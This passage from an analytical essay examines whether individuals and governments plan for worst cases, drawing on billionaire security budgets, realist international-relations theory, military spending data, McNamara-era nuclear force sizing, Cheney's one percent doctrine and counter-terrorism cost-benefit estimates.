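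Similar shocks caused much less trouble once they were familiar. A smaller stock-market fall in 1989 and a 1997 default comparable to Penn Central's set off no such retreat, and markets hardly reacted when the hedge fund Amaranth lost heavily in 2006. Caballero and Krishnamurthy argue that people who merely disliked risk would have pulled back whether or not the shock was new. This is suggestive evidence for ambiguity aversion, but it rests on a handful of cases. Some of the retreats may have been ordinary bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Caballero and Krishnamurthy accept that both causes probably contributed.

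In their model, more uncertainty stops changing how much desks hoard past a certain point, as the last two rows of the table show. Enough wealth can also end the excess hoarding. This doesn't happen in the example, where desks have no use for cash outside a crisis and so would hoard the same proportion however rich they were. In the full model, cash is also worth something after the crisis, and each desk wants only a certain amount in an emergency. Once its own money covers that amount, uncertainty about timing no longer affects the desk, and the excess hoarding fails the total and share tests.

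### Security for the very rich

Very rich people come closest to the agents in the thought experiments, who already have enough money to meet their ordinary wants. American companies have to disclose what they spend on their top executives' personal security. Fortune (2025) collected the figures for 2024, and the table compares them with Forbes magazine's rough estimates of the same people's wealth in early 2025.

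| Person | Company's spending on security, 2024 | Estimated wealth | Spending as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | $27 million | $216 billion | 0.0125% |
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | $1.6 million | $215 billion | 0.0007% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | $3.5 million | $99 billion | 0.0035% |
| Tim Cook (Apple) | $1.4 million | about $2 billion | 0.07% |

The least rich of the four has the highest share. Zuckerberg's share has also fallen as his wealth has grown. His company reported spending about $22.6 million on his security and private flights in 2018, when Forbes put his wealth at about $62 billion. His wealth is now about three and a half times as large, while the spending has risen by about a fifth. With the same growth in wealth, the merchant with a single vault, whose spending grew as the square root of his fortune and so failed the share test, would have raised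 his spending by 86%.

These budgets seem to respond more to threats than to wealth. Fortune attributes the general rise in 2024 to a worsening security environment for well-known executives. Nvidia's spending on Huang rose from $2.2 million to $3.5 million as he became famous, while Apple cut its spending on Cook from $2.4 million. Meta added $4 million for Zuckerberg in February 2023, weeks after mass layoffs (Counts and Wagner, 2023, *Meta is bumping Mark Zuckerberg's personal security spending by $4 million*). Meta's shareholders pay for his protection and may have their own reasons to value his survival, so the sums do not measure what he would buy for himself.

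The disclosures also omit what executives pay from their own pockets, security that a company counts as an ordinary business cost, private doctors, lawyers, second homes in quiet countries, and all spending by people whose companies are not listed. In 2023, Wired reported that Zuckerberg was building an estate in Hawaii with an underground shelter, at a total cost of more than $270 million including land. If all of that counted as protection, it would be a single payment of about 0.125% of his wealth. For his yearly spending on safety to reach even 1%, the undisclosed part would have to be about 80 times what Meta discloses.

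A fortune may itself be a form of protection, however, and this is much harder to rule out. Someone who keeps $200 billion could be keeping it partly against dangers he cannot name, or for power, for his company or out of habit, and his accounts would look the same in each case. Spending on bodyguards and shelters is a tiny and apparently falling share of the largest fortunes, but no filing shows how much of the rest is kept out of fear.

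## The record of governments that planned for the worst case

In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that people everywhere have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He blamed this less on greed than on fear. A man who would be content with moderate power still has to seek more, he argued, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. In his view, even kings, who have the most power, keep working to secure it.

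### Why states might never feel safe

The political scientist John Mearsheimer applied a similar argument to governments in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No authority stands above states to protect them, every great power has some ability to attack, and no government can be certain what another intends. Even a state that only wants to survive will therefore want to be stronger than its rivals. It cannot tell how large a lead would be enough, now or in thirty years, so it looks for chances to extend its lead. A state that dominated the world would have nobody left to fear and could stop, but Mearsheimer thinks the oceans make such dominance practically impossible.

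In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks traced arguments of this type to an assumption their supporters rarely state. His subject was neorealism, the theory that the lack of a world government largely explains how states behave. Neorealists assume that states respond to the mere possibility of war, whereas other realists assume that they respond to its probability. Brooks compared the neorealist state to someone who follows minimax, Rawls's maximin rule stated in terms of losses.

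The difference between reasoning from probability and reasoning from possibility matters most when war is unlikely. Suppose that losing a war would cost a country ten years of output, and that matching its neighbour's army would cost 3% of output a year and remove the danger completely. A government that reasons from probability will match the army only if the yearly chance of a losing war is above about 0.3%, while one that reasons from possibility will match it at any chance above zero.

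Brooks lists the reasons neorealists give for worst-case planning: war can destroy a state, a state can never fully know others' intentions, those intentions can change overnight, and only a state's own defences can guarantee its safety. He accepts that all of this might be true but denies that it forces a rational state to plan for the worst. He argues that the assumption that states plan for the worst is psychological, and amounts to saying that governments are very fearful.

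Military spending also takes resources from economic growth, which pays for later arms. Suppose one country spends 30% of its output on its army and grows by 1% a year, while an equally rich neighbour spends 10% and grows by 3%. The neighbour's military budget overtakes the first country's after 56 years. A government that cares only about security could therefore choose either course, depending on how far ahead it looks. Brooks says neorealists assume a short horizon, whereas the endless saving in the theory of consumption depended on patience.

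Scholars also disagree about whether a state can learn enough to relax. Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that states which want only security can usually prove it by making sacrifices that an aggressor would refuse to make. Suppose a government thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and that in any year a peaceful neighbour would have a 60% chance of cutting its army deeply and an aggressive one a 10% chance. The chance that the neighbour is aggressive falls to 14% after one cut and to under 3% after two. Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this kind in 1988 when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men.

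Mearsheimer answers that intentions can change at any time, as if a new administrator had refilled one of Epstein and Schneider's urns, while Kydd treats the neighbour's intentions as fixed, like the ball that stays the same. Deep cuts to the army partly address Mearsheimer's worry, because a new and hostile government would need years to rebuild it.

### What powerful states have spent

The share of national income that the United States spends on its military has fallen a great deal over the long run. If fear of rivals were insatiable, one might expect that share to hold steady or rise. DBnomics' *Defense (as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product)* puts it at 9.2% in 1968, during the Vietnam War, 4.6% in 1979, 5.9% in 1985, 2.9% in 1999, 4.6% in 2010 and 3.0% in 2017. It rose with each war or build-up and then fell back, and the low points of 1999 and 2017 were both well below that of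 1979.

Total military spending did not fall along with its share of GDP. According to Econofact's *U.S. Defense Spending in Historical and International Context* (2024), the United States now spends more on its military, after inflation, than at any time in the Cold War. *UK defence spending* (Boileau and Warner, 2025) puts Britain's share at 7.6% in 1955–56, 3.2% in 1990–91 and 2.3% in 2024–25, while spending rose substantially in real terms. Over these decades, demand for protection in both countries grew when measured by total spending, but not when measured by share of GDP.

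The last ten years are less clear. The table uses figures from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets worldwide.

| Country | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Change in real spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
| China (estimated) | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
| Russia (estimated) | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% |
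| India | 2.5% | 2.3% | +39% |
| United Kingdom | 2.0% | 2.4% | +32% |
| Saudi Arabia (estimated) | 9.2% | 6.5% | +12% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | +41% |

China comes closest to open-ended hedging. Its military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, and over the last decade it has stayed at almost exactly 1.7% of GDP. That steady share doesn't show why spending rose. Chinese planners may have feared a rival that was also growing stronger, or the finance ministry may simply have given the army the same share every year.

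Germany's military spending is a better test of how governments reason than the decline in spending after the Cold War, when Soviet military strength collapsed along with Soviet hostility. Russia had the same nuclear arsenal in 2023 as in 2021, and its army had lost a great deal of equipment. But the evidence about its intentions had changed, and so had the evidence about whether the United States would defend Europe. Germany's spending more than doubled over the decade, which suggests that its government had been judging probabilities all along, since a government that planned for the worst case would have armed earlier.

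Mearsheimer's states want to be stronger than their rivals, and a very rich state can manage that while spending a falling share of its income on its military. The United States still spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, by SIPRI's count. Kenneth Waltz, who founded neorealism, claimed that states suffer if they neglect security. Brooks points out that Waltz never claimed they devote anything like all their resources to it. Jonathan Kirshner, in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, makes the milder claim that states must treat war as a real possibility but need not think it likely. All of these positions are compatible with a military share of 2% or of 10%, so spending data can refute only the cruder claim that the share never falls.

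NATO members agreed in 2014 to spend 2% of GDP on defence, and in 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, of which at least 3.5% must go on the armed forces. If they keep the promise, their defence spending will grow with their economies whatever happens to the threat. A percentage is a convenient way to divide a burden among allies, but the 5% figure does not come from an estimate of Russian strength. It also encourages governments to count other spending as defence. SIPRI mentions a reported Italian attempt to include a bridge to Sicily. The targets don't bind governments, either. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense than the Next 6 Countries* cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that the American share will fall from 2.8% in 2026 to 2.4% in 2036, though the projection uses different definitions from NATO's.

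Defence is also only one kind of protection. When Britain last spent 3.5% of its GDP on defence, in 1987–88, it spent 4.0% on health. Boileau and Warner project that health will take 9.2% by 2035, when defence is due to return to 3.5%. Together they would have risen from 7.5% to 12.7%. Demand for other kinds of protection can therefore rise while the military share falls, as one would expect from Hall and Jones's argument about the value of life.

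### How much nuclear destruction was enough

In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of this "missile gap". By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to lower its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States kept building missiles even though it was ahead.

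Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, explained in a 1967 speech in San Francisco why the United States had built so large a nuclear arsenal. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but had the factories to make many more, and nobody in Washington knew whether it would. He said a planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that Soviet planners had probably reasoned the same way about the Americans. This is the rivalry described in the thought experiments, in which each side's spending endangers the other.

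His department planned for the likely Soviet force, but it also tested its plans against a "greater-than-expected threat", a combination of Soviet advances worse than the intelligence estimates predicted. This testing has no natural limit, because an analyst can always imagine a slightly greater threat. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's office of systems analysis, and his colleague Wayne Smith describe in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) how the office found a limit.

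The analysts started from the requirement that American forces be able to absorb a full Soviet attack and still do the Soviet Union so much damage that its leaders would never start a war. McNamara called this "assured destruction". His figures for sufficient damage varied, but by the late 1960s they were a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The analysts then calculated how much damage different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached their targets. The last column is worked out from their figures.

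| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths, out of 247 million | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% | 15 million |
| 400 | 74 million | 76% | 11 million |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% | 5.5 million |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 77% | 3.3 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 77% | 1.8 million |

Soviet people and factories were concentrated in cities, and a few hundred warheads would have left few large cities to hit. Four hundred delivered warheads comfortably met the criterion, and doubling that number would have destroyed hardly any more industry. So Enthoven and Smith could tell a general who wanted twice as many missiles how little the extra ones would achieve.

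Every additional warhead still does some damage, so buying it passes the marginal test at any number, as the merchant's tenth guard did. To set a stopping point, somebody had to decide how much damage would deter the Soviet leadership, and nobody knew. The flattening of the curve made that decision easier, because a planner who demanded slightly more destruction than 400 warheads could do would soon have needed hundreds more.

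Worst-case assumptions still affected how many missiles the United States had to buy to deliver 400. For illustration, if 80% would survive a Soviet attack and three quarters of the survivors would work and get through, it needed 667. If only 30% would survive, it needed 1,778. Because the assured-destruction rule had fixed the goal, a more pessimistic assumption raised the cost by a definite amount, and it was often cheaper to make missiles harder to destroy, as the Polaris submarines did, than to buy more.

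### Whether later forces kept to the limit

The United States stopped increasing its number of long-range missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. It held that total for more than a decade, although the head of the Strategic Air Command had reportedly asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles alone. The Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missiles around 1970 and kept building, but the United States did not add more.

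From 1970 the United States fitted missiles with several warheads each, and its strategic warheads rose from roughly 4,000 that year to about 10,000 by 1980. McNamara's department had justified the new design as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which might have stopped single warheads. In 1972 a treaty largely removed that danger by restricting each side's defences to two small sites, but the programme continued. The more likely reason for it is that the military wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missile silos as well as cities, which requires more warheads as long as the other side keeps building silos.

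American forecasters did not always assume the worst. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that forecasts made after the missile gap had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Two years later a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, argued that the CIA was too optimistic. Some of the panel's reasoning was such that no observation could have reassured a planner who followed it. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a certain new method of detecting submarines, and suggested that the absence might mean the navy had already deployed it.

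Politics explains some of the numbers without any theory of fear. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the Kennedy build-up largely to campaign promises and to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Whatever its cause, the build-up was not permanent. The whole American stockpile, including short-range weapons that assured destruction never covered, peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by 2023, after arms treaties and the end of the Cold War.

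### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA reported that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney answered that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

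Taken literally, the doctrine treats any probability of 1% or more as 100%. Suppose the attack would cost $1 trillion. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, so a risk-neutral expected-utility planner would pay up to that much to remove the danger, while the doctrine would allow up to $1 trillion. A maxmin expected-utility planner who thought the probability was between 0.1% and 1% would also pay at most $10 billion, a hundredth of what the doctrine allows. Maxmin would allow as much as the doctrine only if the planner's range of probabilities extended to 100%.

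The doctrine would never justify spending more on one threat than the attack would cost, but total spending could keep growing with the number of threats. Ten groups that each had a 1% chance of carrying out a $1 trillion attack would justify spending up to $10 trillion against an expected loss of $100 billion. An analyst who found a hundred such groups could justify ten times as much. But if the analyst described one group with a 1% chance as ten cells with a 0.1% chance each, the doctrine would no longer apply. A 1% chance that the response itself would cause a disaster ought to count as a certainty too, which brings back the paralysis of the strong precautionary principle.

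It is hard to say how far anybody acted on the rule. We know its wording only through one reporter, Suskind, who treats the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an application of it. But the administration's public case for the invasion did not rest on a small chance. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### What the spending would have had to prevent

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, tried to work out whether the response to the attacks of September 2001 was worth its cost. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they put the increase in American spending on domestic security at about $75 billion a year by the end of the decade, without counting the wars. They assumed that the measures already in place would stop half of all losses from terrorism and that the new money would stop another 45%. On that basis the new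 spending breaks even when

attacks per year × loss per attack × 0.45 = $75 billion

They thought the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010 might have done about $100 million of damage. For attacks like that, the answer is 1,667 attempts a year, or more than four a day. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to larger losses.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
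| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly September 2001 with its economic effects | five every six years |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a large city | one every 30 years |

Nothing like the first three rows has ever happened in the United States. One reply is that the spending may have deterred the attacks, but that would mean hundreds or thousands of plots a year were abandoned without a trace. Another is that the damage estimates leave out the effects of fear. A successful attack can stop people flying or start a war, and war has cost far more than the destroyed buildings. But a government partly controls how it reacts, so including these effects may mean using its own overreaction to justify more spending.

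The serious disagreement is over the last row. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not, which means a yearly chance of about 7%. If he was right, and if the new spending stopped 45% of such attacks, it paid for itself twice over. Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that a terrorist group would have to clear about twenty hurdles to get a working bomb. With an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. That estimate is fragile, because one corrupt official with access to a finished weapon would remove most of the hurdles. Still, the two figures are so far apart that whether the spending was worthwhile depends on which one is accepted, whatever one thinks of ambiguity aversion. Airport screening, which took a good part of the money, also probably wouldn't stop a bomb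 in a shipping container.

Mueller and Stewart complain that the officials responsible had not done this arithmetic. In 2010, a National Research Council committee found that the Department of Homeland Security's methods for analysing terrorism risk were not yet good enough to support its decisions.

US counter-terrorism spending eventually fell. A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, added up everything the government labelled as counter-terrorism, including the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and reached $2.8 trillion for 2002 to 2017. Annual spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008, sixteen times the 2001 level, and was $175 billion in 2017. As a share of GDP, it fell from about 1.8% to 0.9% between those two years. Most of the decline came from lower war spending, and the 2017 share was still around six times what it had been before the September 11 attacks.

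### Telling fear of the unknown from its rivals

Some of this increase can be explained without worst-case reasoning, because a planner with a single prior should also have become more worried after September 2001. Under the common type of prior described earlier, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 1, the estimated chance of a disaster next year is 0.3% after 30 years without one. One disaster raises that to 3.4%, and each quiet year afterwards lowers it only slightly. Real plots added to the evidence, including a 2006 plan to blow up several airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives.

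Fear of blame also keeps precautions in place. An official who removes one gains little if nothing happens and may lose her career if an attack follows, while the public pays for keeping it. She can therefore know the odds exactly and still keep every measure. American airports made most passengers take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025 because one man had tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and the rule could have lasted that long without anyone believing the worst case.

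An agency that can spend its money only on security has no reason of its own to stop, like Bostrom's machine after it has made its paperclips. The limit has to come from a legislature that also wants roads and pensions, and the fall in the American military share suggests that legislatures usually impose one.

A government that planned consistently for the worst case would guard against every catastrophe it could not rule out, including those that received little public attention. The United States did not do this consistently. Congress expanded grants to help states and cities prepare for public health emergencies after the attacks of 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, but the grants then fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, without adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the government spent trillions in response to terrorism. Experts warned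 of a pandemic throughout, and nobody could have given a reliable probability for one. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans.
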